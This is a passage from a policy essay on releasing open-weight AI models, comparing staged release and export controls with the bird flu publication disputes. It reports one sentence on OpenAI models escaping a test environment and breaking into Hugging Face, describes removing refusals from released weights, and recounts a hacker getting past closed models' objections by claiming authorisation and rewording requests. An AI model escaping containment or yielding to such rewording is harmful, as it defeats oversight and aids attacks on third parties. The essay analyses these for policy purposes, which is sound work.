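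After a developer writes a patch, users still have to install it. The software industry normally discloses a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available. If one of Z.AI's partners had found a flaw on 14 August and the software's developer had patched it the same day, users would normally have had until late September to update, but GLM-5.3's weights were public a month before that.

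Z.AI's delay appears to make even less difference if repair time is counted from Mythos. At the faster rate of repair, the share of flaws left would have fallen from about 5% on 14 August to 4% on 28 August. Defenders would have done most of their preparation with other companies' models, in the four months before Z.AI's announcement.

The calculation makes delay look more effective than it is, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw and 3% of 10,000 is still about 300. Programmers also keep writing new flaws, and each stronger model may find old ones that earlier models missed.

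### Why delay does less for biology

Software suits this kind of delay because the same model can find the weakness, help to write the repair and check that it works. The developer can then send the repair to millions of machines. Biological defences such as vaccines take much longer. If it took five years to close half of the gaps in biological defences, about 94% of them would remain after five months. (That rate is also invented, and biologists have no list of gaps to work through.)

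A delay can still help in biology by giving evaluators time to measure the danger. Two weeks is rarely enough. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and recruiting them and analysing the results took additional time. If such a trial showed that a model gave beginners substantial help, the developer could withhold the weights or train a new version without the hazardous material. Publishing the weights a few months later would achieve little by itself, because defences would hardly have changed.

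AISI's estimate of the gap between open-weight and frontier models does not apply to biology either, because AISI tested only hacking. The gap in biology could be smaller or larger.

### Whether delay is only ceremony

Activation-level jailbreaking makes publishing the weights the decisive stage of a release. However gradual the earlier stages are, publication lets users cheaply remove the refusals that guarded the model until then, so a developer should base the decision to publish on tests of the model without them.

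Activation-level jailbreaking is only part of the reason for staged release. Recent open-weight models seldom refuse hacking requests anyway, so for hacking it matters more that publishing the weights ends filtering and monitoring.

Some critics doubt that the earlier stages accomplish much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He described an unskilled hacker who had used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models that the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past every objection by using milder wording. If a hosted service stops so little misuse, releasing the weights may add less danger than the developer supposes.

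This is good evidence that hosted safeguards can fail, but it doesn't show that delay is useless. Uren wanted governments to focus on securing computer systems, which takes time. The more certain it is that a capability will spread, the more valuable that time becomes. Anthropic had no power to stop Z.AI from releasing GLM-5.3, but somebody who downloaded it in August could not use the 271 flaws that Mozilla had fixed that spring against anyone who had updated Firefox.

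The criticism that staged release is a formality is more convincing when a developer presents the delay as a safety check. A check can affect the decision only if some result would lead the developer to withhold the weights. Outsiders can't tell whether such a result exists unless the developer names it beforehand and then reports what the check found. OpenAI came closest to doing this with gpt-oss, when it tested an altered version of the model and compared it with a model it had already rated. Z.AI announced a release date for the GLM-5.3 weights and kept to it.

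## What the disputes over publishing gain-of-function research show

Biologists faced a similar question years before AI developers did, about gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. In late 2011, a US advisory panel recommended that two journals leave sensitive details out of papers describing such research on bird flu, but it changed its mind a few months later.

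The dispute bears on two separate decisions in AI. Researchers who publish a way of removing refusals are sharing a method, as the bird flu researchers did. A developer that releases weights is distributing a working tool, and the closest match in biology would be mailing samples of the virus to anyone who asked.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, then altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier called his team's result "probably one of the most dangerous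 viruses you can make" (*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*).

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, reviewed both papers but had no legal power over the journals. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that scientists had no precedent for withholding publicly funded results because of possible misuse at such a late stage.

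The board nevertheless voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports. It wanted the journals to omit the details needed to repeat the work. Health officials would still learn that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which had been uncertain. In January 2012 the two team leaders and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

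The board did not mean to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them, but no organisation took on the job of deciding who those people were and sending them the full papers. "The truth is that they found out they couldn't make redaction work," said Ken Berns, a member of the board. Berns told *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international channel for the details and that no agency was willing to run one. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication at the end of a World Health Organization meeting.

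The US government then asked the board to consider revised versions of the papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board met in late March and unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought that the altered viruses in Fouchier's manuscript did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not enable misuse in the near term. The minority thought that they appeared to be both, and called the data "immediately and directly enabling". The majority also expected the findings to help officials watch for dangerous strains, but the minority doubted that existing surveillance could detect such a virus before it spread, and worried that officials would concentrate on the wrong mutations.

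The reversal does not show that the original concern was mistaken. The board still believed that both papers could be misused, and it wanted Fouchier's to leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus that was both lethal and airborne. Its view of the danger had changed, but it had also lost the option of giving the details only to people who needed them, and it said there was still a pressing need for a way to do that.

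On 20 April the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, endorsed publication. But CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper. Such laws usually cover goods like weapons and sensitive equipment, but the government held that they also covered the manuscript. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and soon received one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set aside that ruling in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish such work.

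### From reviewing papers to funding research

The board thought reviewers should look for dangers early in a research project. By the time a manuscript is ready, the altered virus exists and several people know how to make it. US policy has since focused on which experiments the government should fund.

In February 2013 the US health department set seven conditions for funding research that would make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Epstein thinks the most important condition is that natural evolution must be able to produce the same virus. Without it, researchers could create a danger that would probably never have arisen otherwise, to study how to defend against it.

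A series of accidents at government laboratories reopened the argument in 2014. In one, staff contaminated samples of a milder bird flu with H5N1. One group of scientists wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until somebody had measured the risks and benefits. Another group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely, and that its benefits were hard to predict. In October the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

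The health department ended its part of the pause in December 2017, under rules based on the pathogen an experiment was likely to produce rather than the one it started from. Some researchers objected that nobody can know an experiment's result beforehand. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project to find out whether it should have been done. The rules were also more cautious about publication. Under the 2013 conditions, researchers were expected to share their results broadly, while the new rules called for results to be "responsibly communicated".

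In seven years the department evaluated only four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create pathogens of this kind. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. But if their answers were accurate, most of the relevant research was not being reviewed.

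A broader policy followed in May 2024. Epstein criticises it for dropping the principle that researchers should not build a pandemic virus that would otherwise be unlikely to emerge. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to halt or review funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the policy.

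The replacement came in July 2026. According to a Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), it bars federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily and the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. An independent board will now assess projects that may fall under the ban, instead of the funding agencies. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

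Scientists disagree about the new US policy on risky pathogen research, and some who favour tighter regulation think its wording is too vague (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said it could prove too lax or too strict. The 40 projects the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the restrictions could leave countries less prepared for outbreaks. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until late November, to issue detailed guidance.

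### Horsepox and methods that are already known

All these US rules apply only to government-funded research, so they would not have stopped the horsepox experiment, which a pharmaceutical company paid for in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine. In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a paper in *PLOS ONE* on how they had made the horsepox virus in Canada from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, is thought to be extinct in nature. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories.

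Supporters of publication argued that it would give an attacker little new help. Other scientists had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and the techniques were well known. Evans had told a WHO committee about the horsepox result in 2016, and the press had reported it in 2017. The journal's committee on research with potential for misuse concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, disputed the benefits and questioned whether the world needed another smallpox vaccine.

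The argument that a method is already known is strongest for specialists, who might have worked out the steps from earlier papers, and weaker for people with less experience. A new paper gathers scattered knowledge and shows that the approach works, so a reader no longer has to risk spending months on something that might fail.

The argument can also be repeated indefinitely. If the poliovirus work justified publishing the horsepox paper, the horsepox paper could justify publishing the next one. Risk can build up in the same way when developers compare each new model only with the latest one released.

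### What attackers and defenders gain from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, accept only part of this argument. They agree that a paper adds less risk if attackers could have made the discovery themselves. But they say researchers should not justify publishing by arguing that another team will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers have already revealed most of it. Instead, researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

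They also give a reason not to judge a publication only by what the most capable attackers could do. In 2019 two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published it, to show that OpenAI's partial release was futile because a malicious group could easily rebuild the model too. A well-funded government probably could have, but many other people who might misuse such a model have less money and expertise.

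Publication helps most the people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Let *A* be the share of a group that could use a publication, and *D* the share of those people who would have had the same ability anyway. Publication then newly enables this share of the group:

*A* × (1 − *D*)

The table applies the formula to a paper on removing refusals and then to a ready-made altered model that somebody later publishes. All the inputs are invented.

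| Publication | Reader | Could use it (*A*) | Would have had the ability anyway (*D*) | Newly enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Casual user | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Research paper | Programmer with some training | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| Research paper | Specialist | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Altered model | Casual user | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Altered model | Programmer with some training | 100% | 80% | 20% |
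| Altered model | Specialist | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A paper and a finished model therefore help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar distinction within AI research. Scientific insights mostly help highly capable groups, computer code helps less capable ones, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

Defenders gain from publication only if a remedy exists and they can apply it, as they usually can with a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software patches with a 2003 paper on the master-key systems of large buildings, which showed that someone with an ordinary key could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

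They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their framework leaves out benefits other than security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a publication could reduce security and still be worthwhile.

### Publishing the refusal finding

The paper by Arditi and colleagues is much like the one on master keys. It described a weakness in systems already in use, and no update could repair the copies people had downloaded.

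In a short ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusals, but did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing weights. They thought the risk of misuse might be fairly low at the time but could become significant in the near future. They hoped their work would help build a scientific consensus on the limits of current safeguards, which could inform policy. They also published their code.

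The formula supports much of their reasoning. The paper was little help to people who could already fine-tune refusals away, and they count towards *D*. It was also little help to people with no technical background, because they could not have used it or its code.

The statement did not cover what others might build on the method. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that a paper without practical tools often leads to further work that makes the result easier to use. That happened in late 2025, when a developer other than Arditi and colleagues released the software that automated the attack. A researcher deciding whether to publish a method should expect someone to write such software.

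Withholding the refusal paper would probably have gained little time. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso had posted early experiments on refusal in 2023, and other teams were studying how models represent harmful requests. Redacting it would also have been difficult. The NSABB could separate the warning that H5N1 might spread between mammals from the details of how to make it do so, but the refusal paper's title states its central finding, and a specialist who knew that could probably have worked out the rest. Keeping the code private might have slowed less experienced readers.

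Publication also helped defenders. The general warning was not new, but evaluators gained a way to remove a model's refusals with little compute before testing it, and researchers gained another attack to try on new defences.

In November 2026 Arditi told Stokel-Walker of being torn about whether Hugging Face should host altered models, not about whether the 2024 paper had been a mistake. Somebody could support publishing the finding and still oppose hosting thousands of altered models, because developers learned something about their safeguards from the paper, while most altered models only save users the trouble of removing the refusals themselves.

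Hugging Face has not set a clear limit either. Its policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests may have other uses. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October the company took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Other models marketed for the same purpose stayed up, and the company did not answer questions about why it treated them differently.

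### Comparing a virus paper with a set of weights

The bird flu papers resemble the refusal paper more than they resemble the release of a model. The table compares all three.

| | Bird flu papers | Refusal finding | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Advanced laboratory skills | Some knowledge of machine learning, until software automated the attack | Little, if someone shares an altered copy |
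| Materials needed | A virus and a specialised laboratory | The model's weights and a few dollars of computing | A laptop for a small model, data-centre hardware for a large one |
| Copying | Anyone can copy the text, but each group has to make the virus | One person can alter a model and share it with everyone | Each copy is perfect and costs almost nothing |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a paper | Nobody can recall a paper | Nobody can recall the copies |
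| Chance of a fix | Vaccines and better surveillance, which take years | None for weights already released | Patches for software flaws, slower defences in biology |
| Who reviewed or reviews | An advisory board, the journals and two governments | Mainly the researchers | Usually the developer |

Skill and materials make the greatest difference, and their importance depends on the field. In biology, the user still has to do the laboratory work, so weights are more like an excellent textbook with a patient tutor than a sample of a virus. In hacking, a model can do much of the work itself, so weights are like a working tool.

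The bird flu papers have been public since 2012, and nobody is publicly known to have used them in an attack. That is weak evidence that it would be safe to release a model that can carry out an attack for its user, because anyone using the papers would still have to do all the laboratory work. Even in biology, a model can help more than a paper can, by answering follow-up questions and helping to find mistakes.

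Neither a paper nor a set of weights can be withdrawn once published. A model becomes less useful to an attacker as better ones appear and defenders fix the flaws it can find, but a method for removing refusals can keep working on later and much larger models. Publishing the method therefore affects releases that its discoverers could not have assessed.

The comparison is also weaker for accidents. Laboratory accidents prompted the 2014 funding pause, and an escaped virus can spread without anyone choosing to pass it on, whereas weights normally spread because people copy them. Accidents can happen with private models too, as when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, but training and studying a model usually poses less risk to the public than creating a pandemic virus.

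### Sharing sensitive data in tiers

Wittmann and colleagues (2025) set up the kind of restricted sharing that the NSABB had been unable to arrange. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, they studied the software that companies use to check DNA orders and found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them. They worked with the software's makers to improve it before publishing in *Science*. The improved versions still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

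The full data would have helped people evade the checks, but other researchers needed some of it to verify the results and improve the software further. Wittmann and colleagues published the main findings and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access explain who they are and how they plan to use the material, and approved applicants sign an agreement before receiving it.

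The arrangement avoids the main problem of 2012 because an organisation had agreed to run it before the paper appeared. It also has its own funding, a plan for another organisation to take over if necessary, and a procedure for releasing material that is no longer dangerous. But the case was easy in some respects. The companies that most needed the information were few and easy to identify, and they had a partial fix ready when the paper came out.

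AI researchers could use a similar system for new attacks on safeguards. Suppose a team found a cheap way to restore the biological knowledge that a developer had filtered out of a model. It could publish that the attack works, along with its cost and success rate, but give the code only to developers and vetted evaluators. Developers would learn that they could not rely on filtering, while a casual attacker would still have to work out the method. This would be less useful for a finding like that of Arditi and colleagues, because stating the main result reveals much of the method.

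Tiered access is a poor substitute for publishing weights. Only some flu researchers and health officials needed the full bird flu papers, but far more people have legitimate uses for an open-weight model. Weights shared this way could also leak, as LLaMA's did. But if a model is too dangerous to publish, tiered access would at least let some vetted researchers study it.

### Which lessons carry over

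The NSABB's advice to start early also applies to AI. Before training, a developer can decide what to leave out of the data, and before testing, it can decide which results would stop it from publishing the weights. A developer also has an advantage over a virologist, because it can finish the model, test it privately and still decide not to release it.

The 2017 rules' focus on what an experiment produces also applies to model weights. Under those rules, a harmless starting point did not exempt a project if it was likely to produce a dangerous virus. The equivalent for weights is to judge a model by what people could turn it into, including by removing its refusals.

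Epstein's figures on the health department's reviews suggest that very few models may get outside review under such a rule if developers decide which ones are dangerous enough to need it. A government could reduce this problem by requiring review of every model above some level of general ability, although many harmless models would then be reviewed too.

The principle that researchers should create only dangers that might arise anyway also applies to some safety research. OpenAI trained copies of gpt-oss to be dangerous because attackers could do the same after release, and it kept those copies private. In biology, the principle was a condition for making a virus in a secure laboratory. It did not cover distributing one, so it does not justify publishing a dangerous model on the ground that another developer will soon match it.

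The US government controls virus research mainly through funding. It pays for much of the research, so it can set conditions, and a university that breaks them may lose its grants. This method does not carry over to leading AI developers, which rely mostly on private money. To bind them, as with privately funded virus research, a government would need a law, which would apply only within its own jurisdiction.

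Voluntary restraint is also harder to arrange for open-weight models than it was for flu research. In 2012, 39 researchers in a specialised field, including the leaders of both teams, began a temporary pause in their experiments. Developers of open-weight models compete for customers and influence, and one that withholds a model may lose both to a rival that releases its own.

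## Whether limits work when other developers release anyway

A general objection to limits on open weights is that developers compete. If one company withholds a model, or one government forbids its release, people can use another developer's model instead. The company then loses customers, and the country loses influence, without anyone becoming safer. Supporters of limits reply that the alternative model is usually less capable for a while, which gives defenders time, and that restraint by a leading developer makes it easier for others to hold back.

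How much a limit achieves depends on how many attackers switch and how useful they find the alternative. Let *σ* be the share of attackers who switch to another model, and *k* the harm each of them can do with it, relative to the restricted one. The limit then prevents this share of the harm:

1 − *σ* × *k*

As an invented example, if 90% of attackers switch to a model that enables 60% as much harm and the rest give up, the limit prevents 46% of the harm. If they all switch to an equally useful model, it prevents none. A limit therefore loses most of its effect as rival models catch up, which in hacking has recently taken months, but the harm it prevents in the meantime still counts.

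If another developer's model is good enough to make a limit useless against attackers, most defenders can use that model too. It is therefore hard to argue both that the limit is futile and that it deprives defenders of something essential. Both claims can be true only if attackers can switch models more easily than defenders. For example, a bank may have rules against using Chinese models that don't apply to criminals.

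The claim that restraint sets a norm is harder to test. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks on safety grounds, after Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their strongest hacking models. That could be an early sign of a norm, but Z.AI may have had other reasons, and it published the weights on schedule.

### The restriction of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two closed models, and a Chinese developer released a strong open-weight model within days.

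| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 13 June | Z.AI offers GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.AI publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
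| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again |

The department acted under export-control law. Its letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them.

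Accounts of the jailbreak behind the order differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

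Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found something far more serious, a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, and the government had an interest in defending its order. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export-control bureau told Congress that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies.

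### Whether the order caused the Chinese release

Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 little more than a day at most after Anthropic received the order, which is not enough time to train a large model. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June in Washington, which was 5:21 a.m. on 13 June in Beijing. These dates support a much weaker claim than the one in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, where Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write, "None of this was coincidence," and present GLM-5.2 as a response to the order.

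The order does not explain the publication of the weights either. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, and CAISI date the publication to 16 June. But Z.AI had already promised at the 13 June launch to release the weights the following week, and it had released GLM-5.1 in similar steps in March, according to Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched*.

The order may have affected Z.AI's marketing. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* quotes the company's promise of "no regional limits, technical access without borders", which would have appealed to foreign customers who had just lost Fable 5. But the slogan also describes the model's ordinary permissive licence, so it may not have been a response to the order.

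There is little evidence on how many users the order drove away. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. The order was less than three weeks old when they wrote, so it cannot account for a rise over 18 months. Price is a more likely reason, since Willison found most providers charging $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5.

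GLM-5.2 was also an imperfect substitute. CAISI judged its general ability similar to that of a closed model from the previous December, and Anthropic's older models remained available throughout. So the order withheld something users could not fully replace for 18 days, though nobody has shown that it prevented an attack.

Graylin and Rosenwasser make a stronger point about trust, much like the Stimson Center's. They argue that foreign customers now have a reason to find a supplier that the US government cannot control. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The loss of trust may last much longer than the restriction did.

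*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) treats the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The order may therefore have achieved part of its purpose, although the filter also blocked more requests from ordinary programmers. Anthropic could add the filter only because it still ran the model.

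Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks by what they add to the tools attackers already have. In one of its examples, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. By the same logic, each capable open-weight release lowers the score of a jailbreak that gets the same help from a closed model. The scale is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would be a weaker basis for deciding what to release, because each open model would raise the baseline and make the next one look less dangerous.

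### What export controls can reach

The legal basis for the June order was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a customer's question probably does not "release" a model's technology, because the customer never sees the weights. Giving someone the weights probably does, but the export rules make an exception for widely disseminated software, so they are weakest once anybody can download a model.

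Earlier US policy had the same gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of certain closed models' weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that it excluded published weights. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could have avoided the requirement by publishing them. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

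Stricter controls on open weights would have other problems. An essay in Just Security points out that developers would have to check who was downloading a model, which would end open access, and that export controls do little about domestic misuse. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) adds that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods.

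US export law also has little influence over a Chinese developer's decision to publish model weights. The Commerce Department has put Z.AI on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the developer, but Z.AI still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. According to another Just Security essay, export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI when developers around the world share and adapt open models.

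### What governments assume about refusals

CAISI accepts that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. If the government had applied the reasoning behind the June order to open weights, it could hardly have allowed any highly capable open-weight model. In practice, US policy has been more permissive.

In July 2024, the month after Arditi and colleagues published their attack, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. It thought the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but wanted officials to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. That advice is now out of date because it predates open-weight models that can build working browser exploits.

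More recent US measures are mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary pre-release review of new models' hacking abilities. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published its framework by 13 October and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, none of which is Chinese, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These auditors could check whether a company had tested an open-weight model with its refusals removed, if the standards due in January 2027 require it.

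Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none was law in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which matters most for open weights. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. With open weights, this raises the question of who should pay when someone else has altered the model.

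In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese models. The chairmen assume that refusals offer no lasting protection, writing that people can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards "for a few thousand dollars in compute". They also reject the assumption that Chinese models are still safely six months behind in hacking.

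The chairmen point to break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence of harm involving a Chinese open-weight developer than the cases Booz Allen Hamilton lists. But using a DeepSeek model does not by itself show that the attacker ran it privately or had to remove any refusals.

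The committees' report has no legal force. Its recommendations cover building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, and strengthening defences. Congress was already considering a similar bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An equally capable American open-weight model would give companies an alternative to a Chinese one, but people could still remove its refusals.

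### Rules in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act is binding. It exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights and other basic information under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose such a risk must assess the risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the EU's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

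The law presumes a systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of that number is:

6 × weights used for each token × tokens in the training data

According to Willison, GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights but uses only about 40 billion at a time. By this estimate, a model of that design would reach the EU's limit only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. A capable model could therefore fall below the limit, although the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but that would come too late if the weights were already published.

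China has not settled on a policy for its most capable open models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but he also called for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them, although some observers took the speech as a decision in favour of open weights.

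Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the claim that China will not regulate AI, citing its existing rules. Public-facing AI services in China must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. This shows that checks before release can coexist with a fast-growing industry. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because the checks apply to public services and may not cover downloaded weights.

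There are options between exempting open models from safety rules and banning them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. To meet that duty, a developer would have to do more than train the model to refuse.

### Where control is still possible

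In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". More generally, governments and companies can try to limit harm at four points.

| Point of control | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
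|---|---|---|
| Before publication | The first public copy of a model | Releases by developers in other countries |
| Hosting platforms | Easy access to originals and altered copies | Copies on private machines and other sites |
| Cloud providers | Some misuse of models too large for ordinary computers | Small models and privately owned hardware |
| The target | Attacks that existing defences can block, whichever model the attacker used | Attacks on systems that nobody has repaired |

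A government can keep a model out of circulation altogether only before its weights are published, and that power belongs mainly to the developer's own government. The Dutch government used a similar power under export law when it made Ron Fouchier apply for a licence to submit his bird flu manuscript.

In the United States, a licensing system could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should have free speech protections anyway. These might include a deadline for officials to decide, or a right for developers to challenge a refusal in court.

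Hosting platforms can be uneven in how they control altered models. Hugging Face removed an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that was advertised for cyberattacks, but the same uploader kept another altered copy on the site, Stokel-Walker reports. Users only had to accept certain conditions to get the files. If a site acts on how people advertise a model, an uploader can keep the model and change the description.

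A better rule is hard to write. The developer of the software that automated removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". A site could ban every model altered this way, but that would also remove models that security testers and researchers use. It could instead test what each model will do, but testing thousands of uploads would be expensive.

Enforcement could still make dangerous copies harder to find. Three accounts produced about half of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted, so acting against a few uploaders could greatly reduce the number of convenient versions, at least until other uploaders replaced them. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may also give governments a larger company to hold responsible.

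Some officials have considered action against the original models as well. Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions are "on the table". Liability could make American sites remove Chinese models, but people abroad could still download them from Chinese sites.

Cloud companies have the most influence over large models, which few people can run at home. Willison says GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.51 terabytes. Loading them would require 19 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or five if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size.

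The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that policymakers should pay more attention to cloud services, identity checks, monitoring and security, rather than relying mainly on denying rivals chips. But an attacker can look for the least careful provider. Nine providers were offering GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter by the day after Z.AI published its weights.

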